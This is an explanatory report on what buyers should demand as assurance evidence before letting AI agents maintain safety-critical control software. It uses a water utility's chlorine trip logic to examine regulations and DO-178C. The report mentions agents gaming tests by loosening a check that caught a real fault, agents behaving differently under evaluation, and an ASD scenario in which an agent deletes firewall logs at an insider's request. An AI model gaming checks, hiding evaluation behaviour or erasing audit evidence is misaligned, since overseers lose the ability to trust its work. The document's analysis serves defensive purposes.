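# Procurement standards for autonomous AI agents in safety-critical software maintenance

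## How critical software is maintained, and what changes when an agent does it

Software maintenance means changing software after it has gone into service. Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure people, damage equipment or cut off an essential service. It runs in aircraft, railway signals, power stations and waterworks, often for decades, and over that time engineers fix its faults, close its security holes and move it to new hardware. Until recently, people made nearly all of these changes themselves, with tools that did narrow, predictable jobs. AI agents can now do much of this work. An AI agent here is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text and code to generate more of both) to plan its work and operate tools for reading, editing, testing and sometimes installing code.

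Vendors are offering such agents to government bodies and utilities, which have to decide what to require before giving one access to a critical system. Procurement standards put those requirements in writing. The main requirement is assurance evidence, meaning records, test results, analyses or proofs that support a stated claim about safety or security and that an independent reviewer can check. The evidence worth requiring depends on what maintenance involves and which parts of it the agent would do.

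### The work, and one example of it

The international standard *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021) gives two reasons for maintaining software. Operation reveals problems that testing missed, and the software's surroundings change as users want new things, operating systems are updated, and connected systems alter their interfaces. *Software Maintenance*, in the software engineering profession's guide to its body of knowledge (SWEBOK), sorts the work into corrective, adaptive, perfective and preventive. Fault correction and most security patches are corrective. Fitting a program to a new processor is adaptive, and so is porting, in which engineers move old code to a new language or platform because nobody sells or supports the old one any more. Porting is the hardest of these to check, since every line may change while the behaviour has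 to stay the same.

Take an invented but ordinary case. A water utility adds chlorine to drinking water with a dosing pump. Too much chlorine can harm the people who drink the water, so a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, stops the pump when something looks wrong. Equipment of this sort belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop: a sensor measures something, a controller works out a response, and an actuator carries it out. Here the sensor measures the chlorine level and the actuator is the pump's switch. The controller stops, or "trips", the pump under this rule:

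(level high AND pump running) OR sensor fault

Each of the three conditions is true or false, which gives eight combinations. The controller should issue a trip in five of them: the four with a sensor fault, and the one in which the sensor works, the level is high and the pump is running.

The sensor sends readings to the controller over the plant network. A communications library, which is ready-made code from an outside supplier, handles the messages. If no valid reading arrives for 10 seconds, the controller registers a sensor fault. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the library that lets an attacker on the network forge readings. The supplier's corrected version checks every message more thoroughly, but on this old controller the checks sometimes delay a reading by more than 10 seconds. The utility therefore has to patch the library and raise the timeout to 30 seconds so that the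 pump does not stop unnecessarily.

The library flaw has a close real-life counterpart. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's search for flaws in widely used software, describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a hole in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could use it to forge the digital certificates that machines use to prove their identity to each other. The library's maintainers have since patched it, but every device with the old version still needs the update.

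### From problem report to installation

The utility's change starts as a problem report. An engineer checks that the controller contains the affected version of the library and reproduces the flaw on a spare unit, because otherwise the utility could end up fixing a problem the plant does not have.

The next step is change impact analysis, which identifies the requirements, code, tests and hazards that the proposed change can affect. The patch affects every message that the controller receives. The timeout is only a single number, but it determines when "sensor fault" becomes true, and the trip rule depends directly on that condition. With the new value, the pump can go on dosing for 20 seconds longer after its sensor has died. That may hardly matter if the chlorine mixes into a large tank, but it may matter a good deal if the chlorine goes directly into a main. The code doesn't show which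 case applies, so the analysis has to draw on the utility's hazard study and the people who know the pipes.

An authorized person then approves the work, and an engineer makes the edit. The engineer also updates the links between each requirement and its code and tests, in both directions, which the standards call traceability. The rule of independence requires that nobody check their own work, so a colleague reviews the change. Testers rerun the old tests to check that existing functions still work (regression testing) and add new ones for the 30-second limit. After a final approval, a technician loads the new program into the controller, normally during a planned quiet period and with the old version ready to restore.

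The ISO/IEC/IEEE sequence includes two approvals, one before the modification and one after a review of the modified system. An agent that takes a problem report and returns a finished, tested patch an hour later has skipped the first approval, unless the buyer makes it stop there.

### How much rigour, and against what

How thoroughly this work must be done depends on the software's integrity level, which is set by the consequences of failure. In civil aviation, where DO-178C is the main software standard, the levels run from A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Software that moves an airliner's flight-control surfaces is typically level A, while a cabin entertainment system may be level E.

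IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, grades in the other direction, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the mildest, to SIL 4, the most severe. Each grade applies to a safety function, such as "stop the pump when the chlorine is too high", and has a numerical target. For a function that acts only occasionally, on demand, SIL 2 requires an average probability of failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 each time the plant needs it, and SIL 3 is ten times stricter. A hazard study might well put the chlorine function at SIL 2. The grade depends on what happens if the function fails, so it is the same for a one-line edit as for a rewrite, whether a person or an agent makes the change.

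Safety concerns harm from faults and accidents, while security concerns harm that somebody intends. IEC 62443, the main family of industrial security standards, has a separate scale for security. The two goals can conflict. Suppose the patched library rejects any message whose certificate has expired, which is sound security practice. When the chlorine sensor's certificate expires, the controller discards accurate readings, registers a sensor fault and stops the pump, and undisinfected water flows towards people's taps. This happens even though every component worked as designed. A buyer who asks an agent only for a secure patch, or only for a safe one, could get this result.

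### What a coding agent is made of

A coding agent has five parts that matter to a buyer. The model produces the text and code. The instructions define the job and what to leave alone ("update the library, change the timeout, do not touch the trip rule"). Tools such as a file search, an editor, a compiler and a test runner let the agent act. Permissions determine which files, machines and networks those tools can reach. Memory keeps notes from one step or session for the next. An ordinary program, usually called the harness, connects these parts. It sends the model the instructions and some of the code, and the model returns a next action, such as "search for the timeout". The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns an answer instead of an action, or the harness reaches a limit and stops it.

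Larger setups run several of these loops at once. The harness Anthropic offers to security teams helps its model map a codebase, start subagents that scan parts of it, sort their findings and write reports.

Given enough access, an agent can take some part in every step of the sequence.

| Step | What an agent can do | Access this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem report | Match the flaw to the controllers that contain the library | Read the code and the equipment list |
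| Reproduction | Write and run a test that triggers the flaw | An isolated test machine |
| Impact analysis | Trace what the change touches and draft the study | Read code, requirements and hazard records |
| Edit | Write the patch and the new timeout | Write to a working copy |
| Review | Criticise a change that another agent or a person wrote | Read the proposed change |
| Regression test | Run old tests, add new ones, diagnose failures | A simulator or spare controller |
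| Approval | Assemble the record for the person who signs | Read the records |
| Installation | Load the program and watch the first readings | Credentials for the live controller |

The risk rises unevenly down that table. If a reviewer notices that a draft impact analysis is poor, the only loss is some of the reviewer's time, whereas a poor installation affects the water.

One of the utility's old tests cuts off the sensor and expects a trip after 10 seconds. Once the timeout is 30 seconds, this test fails and has to be changed to match the new requirement, so an agent working on the patch has a legitimate reason to edit tests. But the agent could also get every test to pass by loosening another test that had caught a real mistake. The test results would look the same in both cases. Human programmers can do this too, but the usual defence is that a different person owns the tests. Letting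 an agent handle both the edit and the tests in one run removes that defence unless someone restores it.

### Why buyers are under pressure

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of security work. In the first month or so of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is included in much other software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious-looking findings from that scan and confirmed 90.6% as real. Repair was far slower. Of 530 high or critical flaws reported to the projects' maintainers, 75 had a patch by 22 May 2026. Across all severities, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had been patched, according to dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) relayed to its security mailing list. These counts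 come from early in the usual 90-day disclosure period and miss some quiet fixes, so they understate the eventual repair rate. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design patches fast enough.

An agent that writes the patch is the obvious remedy, and such agents are already on sale. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool used a model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. This is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of those patches broke something else, which the owner of a chlorine pump would want to know.

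Attackers have the same models, or soon will. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on tests in which the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The models worked from information the researchers supplied and attacked nothing real, so the result overstates what an outsider could do without that information. But Frenos's co-founder thought a more capable harness could have raised the scores.

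Defenders struggle mostly with old equipment and thin staffing. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing threat information, warned in its bulletin *Claude Mythos Preview* that sectors relying on ageing operational technology (OT), including water, face a notable risk. AWWA (2026), the American water industry's association, surveyed 2,171 people who work in the sector. Their top concern was renewing worn-out infrastructure, followed by paying for it. The survey also found that only 43% of utilities were very or fully able to cover their operating costs from rates and fees. Xylem, an equipment maker with a commercial interest in the figure, says 30% of the US water workforce is due to retire by 2030. Even utilities with enough money and staff hesitate to patch because, as Sabin noted, testing and upgrading can interrupt service.

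AI companies are offering to help fill this gap. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a programme that gives water systems, electricity providers and local governments access to OpenAI's models. A month later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would provide models and on-site engineers to those defending operational technology (OT) in power, water and transport. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that OT firms were already seeking access to Mythos in May, before either offer.

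AI use in these sectors is uneven. On the US grid, a Sandia National Laboratory system uses language models to help operators detect cyber threats and locate their source. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) reports 95% accuracy. The laboratory will next study hallucination, the tendency of these models to produce false information, which could cause a missed attack or a false alarm. In water, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* reports that only 2% of utilities were using AI at scale, though this trade report drew on little more than a hundred professionals. Detecting a threat also requires much less trust in the AI than rewriting a controller's program, since an operator can investigate an alarm before anything physical changes.

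### What the evidence can be about

A buyer might seek evidence about the change itself, such as whether a patch closes the flaw, whether a timeout does what the utility wants, and whether the trip rule is still intact. Reviews, tests and proofs can provide this evidence, and most of it holds regardless of who wrote the code. But it covers only one change, so next month's patch will need its own evidence.

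Evidence about the agent would carry over from one change to the next. It covers how often the agent produces sound work on tasks like the utility's, and what it does when a task is unclear or beyond it. The buyer has to define "the agent" strictly, because a trial tests a particular model with particular instructions, tools, permissions and memory. If the vendor replaces the model or the utility grants a new permission, the old results describe a system that has since changed. The Frenos remark about harnesses is the same point from the attacker's side.

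The organisation and safeguards around the agent can limit how far a bad patch gets, but they do not make the agent less likely to produce one. How well they limit it depends on who approves patches, who can halt a run, what the credentials allow, whether the old program can be restored to the controller within minutes, and whether anyone on shift understands the chlorine system well enough to notice a problem.

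Careful human review can make up for thin evidence about an agent, up to a point. If the agent only drafts the chlorine patch, and engineers who know the plant review and test it as they would a new colleague's work, the utility needs fairly little evidence about the agent. If the agent will install the patch unsupervised at night, the checks on the change have to run without human judgement, and the utility needs far more evidence that the agent and its safeguards are reliable.

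## What governments and regulators already ask buyers to require

None of the main official rules or guidance documents specifically covers AI agents that maintain safety-critical software, so a buyer has to assemble requirements from purchasing rules for government AI, security rules for power companies, European product law and a fast-growing body of advice. These sources differ in legal force. A US federal agency must follow White House purchasing rules, and a power company that breaks the grid security standards risks a fine, but a town waterworks can ignore the published advice on AI without breaking any rule.

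### Federal agencies in the United States

Two memoranda of April 2025 bind most federal agencies, including those that run dams and power stations. They do not cover city and private utilities or national security systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, regulates how agencies use AI. Vought, who directs the White House budget office (OMB), reserves the strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI can still be high-impact if a person checks its output. The memorandum's examples include safety functions for critical infrastructure, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Agencies make the final decision on whether a use is high-impact, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance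 on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley.

Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If the vendor withholds the model and code, the agency can query the service and observe its outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, model suitability and possible harms. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. This exemption suits a chatbot better than a coding agent, which can cause serious damage on the first day of even a small pilot by loading a faulty program into a live controller.

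The purchase itself comes under the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), usually called M-25-22. Its most useful rule here is that an agency evaluating an AI system independently must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should have no access to that data, which should be as close as possible to what the system will handle in service. For a coding agent, the natural equivalent is a set of old faults from the agency's own controllers, with known correct repairs, that the vendor has never seen and so can't tune the agent to. Agencies may let vendors do the testing, but must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

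Contracts must also let the agency repeat its evaluation regularly, for example every quarter. Agencies are only encouraged, not obliged, to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor go back to the old version if the new one fails. These two terms matter more for AI agents than for most software, because a change of model makes the buyer's test results out of date.

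Agencies are finding all this hard. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. None was for an agent that changes critical code, and the sample was too small to represent federal buying, but a utility would recognize the difficulties. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for comparing vendors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency saved time by using an existing contract, then found that it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for. A utility could acquire a coding agent in much the same way, through an update to its engineering software.

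New buyers also cannot easily learn from earlier ones. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons, and all four agreed to start. NIST officials also told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. Federal buyers, who have a duty to test, therefore have to devise the tests themselves.

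### Power companies

The standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for companies that own or operate the bulk power system, meaning large generators and high-voltage lines, in the United States and much of Canada. They do not cover waterworks or most local distribution. *Powering the Future* (Regan, 2026) reports that President Trump has declared the security of the bulk power system a national emergency. The two NERC standards that matter most here are older than that declaration.

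CIP-010 governs configuration change. For each covered system, the company records a baseline of the operating system or firmware, the commercial and custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. The company must authorize and document any change from the baseline. Before the change, staff identify which security controls it could affect. Afterwards they check that those controls still work and keep the results. For the highest-impact systems, mostly in large control centres, they must also test the change first, either in a test environment or in production in a way that limits the harm. Where the supplier offers a method, they verify that the software comes from that supplier and that nobody has altered it.

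These records are sensible to require for an agent's work, but they concern security controls, so a patch could pass every check and still contain an incorrect trip rule. The baseline list also omits settings. If a power station had a controller like the chlorine one, with its timeout stored as a setting outside the program, an agent could raise the timeout from 10 seconds to 30 without starting the procedure. NERC has been revising CIP-010 to accommodate virtual machines, so a buyer should check which version applies.

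CIP-013, the supply chain standard, requires a company to have a written plan for managing security risks when it buys products or services for its higher-impact systems. The plan must cover how vendors will report incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company will verify software and patches, and how it will control vendors' remote access. To show compliance, the company provides the plan and records that it followed it. The standard expressly excludes the actual contract terms and whether the vendor kept to them. A company could comply fully while knowing very little about the agent it bought.

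A third standard, CIP-004, requires training and background checks for people with access to covered systems. These requirements have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent that holds its own credentials.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure systems, the provider can assess its own compliance. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

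These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A utility buying an agent today can still require the same documents, but only by contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not the product contains AI. A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, list its software components in a software bill of materials, test it regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability after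 learning that attackers are exploiting it. This increases the pressure to patch quickly, which makes it more tempting to let an agent write the patch.

A separate law, the NIS2 Directive, binds the operators themselves through national legislation. Larger energy and water companies must manage security risks in acquiring, developing and maintaining their systems, including how they handle vulnerabilities. That wording covers maintenance by an agent, but it does not specify what evidence about the agent would be enough to comply.

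### Advice for operators of physical equipment

Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US infrastructure security agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance is expressly voluntary. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT), because they may be unreliable and can hallucinate.

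How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. In the chlorine example, judging that the longer timeout is safe is clearly a safety decision. Typing "30" into the program after an engineer has made that judgment is not, although a mistake there can still hurt people. The agencies also foresee AI that updates control logic, and for those cases they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene.

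CISA and its partners want evidence from both the vendor and the operator's own trials. The vendor should explain how a product uses AI, supply a software bill of materials, state where the models run, and warn customers on discovering that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should run trials first on dedicated test equipment, then on a realistic copy with real hardware attached, and only then on the live system. CISA and its partners also prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access to it. An agent could draft a patch under that arrangement but could not install it.

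The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) deals with agents directly. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, again as advice. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

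In one of their scenarios, a company sets up a maintenance agent to install patches and, for convenience, lets it write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Even if the patch works perfectly, evidence of the insider's other actions is gone, and a test of the patch would not detect the loss. A buyer could stage the same request in a trial and should check that the access controls block the deletion regardless of what the model tries to do.

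Several of the other recommendations translate readily into evidence that a reviewer can check:

- a record of every tool the agent used, stored where the agent cannot alter it
- a separate identity for each agent, with credentials that expire when the job ends
- proof that the operator can restore an earlier version
- human approval before any high-impact action, under rules that the agent cannot change

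The agencies have less confidence in testing. They warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They think gaps in current methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. If they are right, a vendor's excellent test score is weak evidence, and logs, narrow permissions and a tested rollback procedure become more important.

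### Agents that are not part of the product

Most of these instruments are written for AI that is part of the product or system being bought or operated. But a coding agent usually runs on an engineer's workstation or in a vendor's cloud, and it changes the controller's program without becoming part of the controller.

| Instrument | Does it reach such an agent? |
|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Yes, where a federal agency uses the agent. The strict rules depend on how far the agency relies on its output |
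| M-25-22 | Yes, if the agency buys the agent. No, if a contractor merely chooses to use one |
| NERC CIP-010 | It reaches the change, whoever makes it, and asks nothing about the agent |
| NERC CIP-013 | Probably, if the agent's vendor supplies software or has remote access to a covered system |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, unless the agent has a continuing role in operating the plant |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It covers the security of an agent sold as software, and patches that a manufacturer ships |
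| Nine-agency principles | Partly, through the advice on AI that updates control logic |
| Six-agency guidance | Yes, directly, but only as advice |

The contractor exception in M-25-22 means that the purchasing rules for AI do not apply if a federal dam operator hires a firm to maintain its software and the firm decides on its own to have an agent write the patches. The Executive Office of the President anticipated this and told agencies to consider whether solicitations should require vendors to disclose their use of AI. Solicitations for critical code surely should, because a buyer that does not know an agent wrote the patch cannot ask for evidence about the agent.

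Whether the AI Act's high-risk duties cover a maintenance agent depends on whether the agent is a "safety component", which the Act defines as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent on a workstation is hard to describe as a component of a pump controller. The Act's preamble adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count, which would seem to exclude a tool that only writes security patches. But an agent with permanent credentials that monitors live controllers and changes them on its own initiative looks much more like part of the plant's operation, and its malfunction could endanger people. The high-risk duties have not begun to apply, so no regulator has had to settle the question.

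Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a controller's manufacturer remains responsible for a patch even if an agent wrote it. But if a utility uses an agent to modify its own controller for its own use, the Act does not cover the change, because the utility has placed nothing on the market. Agents are likely to be used for in-house maintenance of old equipment, whose original supplier may no longer exist.

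### Standards still in progress

The closest thing to a single standard that covers all this is IEEE 3119, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2025 for public bodies buying AI. It is voluntary and covers defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their products, and monitoring the contract. It would have helped with several of the failures that GAO found. But it is a standard for the buying process, so the buyer still has to decide how many regressions to allow, or what an impact analysis for a SIL 2 function must contain.

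In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of control overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, with one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. Federal agencies already use the catalogue, so the overlays would be easy to write into their contracts once finished. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also started an initiative on agent standards, which covers topics such as how an agent proves its identity to other systems.

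The institute has also issued a concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. The profile would set out risks and control objectives for organisations where an AI failure could affect public safety, including how to keep a service running when the AI degrades or fails. The note is a request for comments on the profile's scope and structure, so a vendor cannot comply with it. If a vendor says its agent meets NIST's requirements for agents in critical infrastructure, the buyer should ask which document the vendor means.

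### The low-risk limit and the danger of late patches

Read literally, the May 2026 guidance rules out using agents in critical maintenance. Changing the chlorine controller is not a low-risk task. It is also sensitive, because even to draft a patch, an agent needs much of the logic diagrams, network diagrams and safety information that CISA and its partners count among the data most valuable to attackers.

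If nobody can validate an agent reliably, it is prudent to keep it away from places where its mistakes could injure people. Many operators would also be slow to notice a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is installing security monitoring in its plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but the point holds because an operator who cannot see what is happening on the control network will miss what an agent has done there.

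In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. As AI displaces staff, they expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They therefore urge governments and companies to adopt resilience measures now, while changing direction is still practical. For a maintenance agent, that would be a reason to keep the engineers who can patch the controller without it.

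But refusing the agent leaves the flaw in place. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, describes attackers using AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The coalition, an industry group whose members include sellers of security products, wants government to help bring AI-enabled defences into OT. It has a commercial interest in this, but the backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic reported also supports its case.

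How much an agent would help depends on where the delay arises. Suppose a utility takes 60 days to fix a security flaw: 20 to write the patch, 25 to test it and 15 to wait for a quiet period to install it. An agent that drafts the patch in a day and cuts testing to 13 days would reduce the total to 29. Letting the agent install the patch unsupervised could save at most 15 more days, but the utility waits for a quiet period because a failed installation does less harm then. On these figures, most of the benefit comes from work that never touches the live controller. Unsupervised installation would be more valuable if attackers were already exploiting the flaw and nobody was available to install the patch.

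Temporary protection can also give engineers more time to deal with a vulnerability. NERC's patching rules, in CIP-007, require power companies to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to apply a relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. The water utility could likewise isolate the chlorine sensor's network while its engineers test the new library. This is a weaker defence than a patch, particularly if an intruder is already inside, and a small staff must keep track of every workaround.

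The May guidance can be read less literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval for the high-impact ones. That advice would have little purpose if agents were never involved in high-impact work. If each action is judged separately, drafting a patch on an isolated machine can be low-risk even though the software is critical, while loading the patch into the controller cannot. The objection is that the agencies wrote "only", and that a draft patch is meant to be installed. A tired reviewer may approve it without checking it properly, in which case drafting it was never low-risk. Judging each action separately is the more workable reading, but it is defensible only where reviewers check the patch carefully. It also leaves the sensitivity problem, which a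 utility can reduce by running the model on its own premises and giving it only the files it needs.

A buyer who departs from the advice should say so in writing, and can use the waiver process in OMB memorandum M-25-21 as a model. The memorandum lets a chief AI officer waive one of its safeguards if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver for the specific system, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency normally publishes a summary. A utility's waiver could state the flaw, the danger of waiting, why temporary protection is not enough, exactly what the agent may access or change, and when the permission ends.

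## Evidence from the development process: DO-178C

Aircraft regulators judge software largely by how its developers worked. The industry bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, published the current standard, DO-178C, in December 2011, updating a 1992 version. A water utility does not have to follow it, and the chlorine controller would normally fall under IEC 61508. But DO-178C divides process evidence into small requirements, so a buyer can check whether each one is still useful evidence when an agent does the work.

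In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as one way to comply with the airworthiness rules, but the standard is not law. A company may propose another way if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

### Objectives, levels and independence

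DO-178C mainly lists objectives and the evidence that shows a developer has met them. Work begins with five plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Developers then refine the system requirements in steps. High-level requirements describe what the software must do ("trip the pump if no valid reading arrives for 30 seconds"). The design adds an architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from ("restart the timer on each reading that passes the certificate check"). Programmers write source code from these and compile it into an executable.

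At each step, reviewers compare the result with that of the previous step, and testers run the executable program against the requirements. Configuration management controls versions and changes. Quality assurance staff check that everyone follows the plans, and a liaison process keeps the regulator informed.

The number of objectives depends on the software's level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists the total number of objectives and the required structural coverage for each level. Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercise.

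| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, needing independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Much heavier crew workload, distress to those on board | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | 2 | None |
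| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement. Decision coverage requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Buyers who specify only a DO-178C level may not get independent verification. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists 13 verification objectives and five quality assurance objectives that need independence at level B. At levels C and D, only quality assurance needs independence, so programmers may verify their own code. If a contract required an agent's work to meet "DO-178C level C" and nothing more, the same agent could write, review and test the code, and the only independent check would be whether it had followed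 the plan.

DO-178C allows developers to propose other ways to meet an objective than the activities it describes, subject to the regulator's approval, so nothing in the text forbids using an agent.

### Changing software that a regulator has already approved

Most maintenance is done on software that has already been approved. Under EASA's guidance, a company that wants to modify older software first examines the software's record in use and plans how to resolve any safety-related problems. If audits found deficiencies in the original development process, the company corrects those too. It then conducts a change impact analysis, completes the verification identified in that analysis, and summarizes the results for the regulator.

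This analysis determines what gets rechecked, so a mistake in it can leave affected functions unchecked. If an agent's analysis of the chlorine patch covers the communications library but misses the link from the timeout to the trip rule, nobody reruns the trip tests. Companies limit retesting mainly because it is expensive, and an agent lowers that cost. If the agent can rerun every old test on a simulator overnight, the buyer should require it to do so. The engineers can then spend their time on questions that no old test covers, such as whether 20 more seconds of dosing is safe.

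A company modifying old software may keep using the version of the standard under which the regulator approved that software, if the company has maintained its plans, processes and development environment and can still use them. It may improve them if it records the improvements in revised plans. For new software, a company may keep its pre-2011 processes only if it makes no significant changes to them or to the development environment.

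An agent that replaces the programmers is hard to justify as an improvement to the existing process. If it doesn't count as one, the company has to bring all its processes up to DO-178C, so anyone hoping to use an agent to maintain old avionics cheaply should first ask the regulator whether it would qualify.

### Why should a good process give safe code?

DO-178C does not explain why software that meets its objectives should be safe. Holloway and Graydon tried to recover that reasoning and wrote it up as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a top claim to its supporting evidence and assumptions.

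The main argument has two premises: the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and the executable program satisfies the high-level requirements. If both hold, the program is correct, meaning that it meets the system requirements. Concluding that it is also safe requires assuming that a separate safety process, outside DO-178C, has put everything necessary for safety into the requirements and reviews any requirements that the developers add. For example, if a 30-second timeout is wrongly accepted in the hazard study, DO-178C helps to ensure that the controller implements that unsafe timeout.

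The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how much depends on that assumption. The flight-control software was doing what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

A second argument is that the evidence deserves confidence because the planning, verification, configuration management and quality assurance were adequate. All the differences between level A and level B fall under this argument. Level A adds two objectives and raises the number needing independence from 18 to 30, but it does not change what the software has to do.

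The evidence for both arguments consists entirely of documents, such as plans, requirements, test results and trace data. Holloway and Graydon had to assume that these are complete and consistent, because the standard does not always require anyone to show it. For example, no objective directly requires proof that the software requirements are complete. A thorough and well-organized set of documents from human developers at least suggested that someone had spent weeks thinking about the system, but an agent can write the same documents in an afternoon.

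For many objectives in DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why meeting them justifies the conclusion, so they could write only that it does. The committee behind the standard had tried to produce a full rationale, but its members broadly agreed only that nearly all the objectives were necessary, not on why. This makes agents harder to judge, because a buyer who doesn't know why a rule works can't check whether the reason still holds when an agent does the work.

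The evidence that the process works comes mostly from its track record. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards to ED-12C/DO-178C and ED-80/DO-254* (2023) refers to the current standards' history of successful use, and airliners have flown for decades on software developed this way. But airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and experienced manufacturers, and there are no airliners built without the standard to compare them with. The record therefore supports the combination of all these safeguards, but it cannot show how much DO-178C's objectives contribute.

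Umer offers a rare direct measurement from two comparable aerospace projects. One followed the traditional sequence, finishing each phase before starting the next. The other worked in short cycles that Umer had adapted to DO-178C. This second project met the level A objectives, and its defect density was more than 50% lower. The standard permits both ways of working, so compliance seems to leave room for large differences in quality. The evidence is weak because it rests on one pair of projects, Umer designed the process that performed better, and defect density counts only the defects that somebody found.

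### Which requirements still work for an agent

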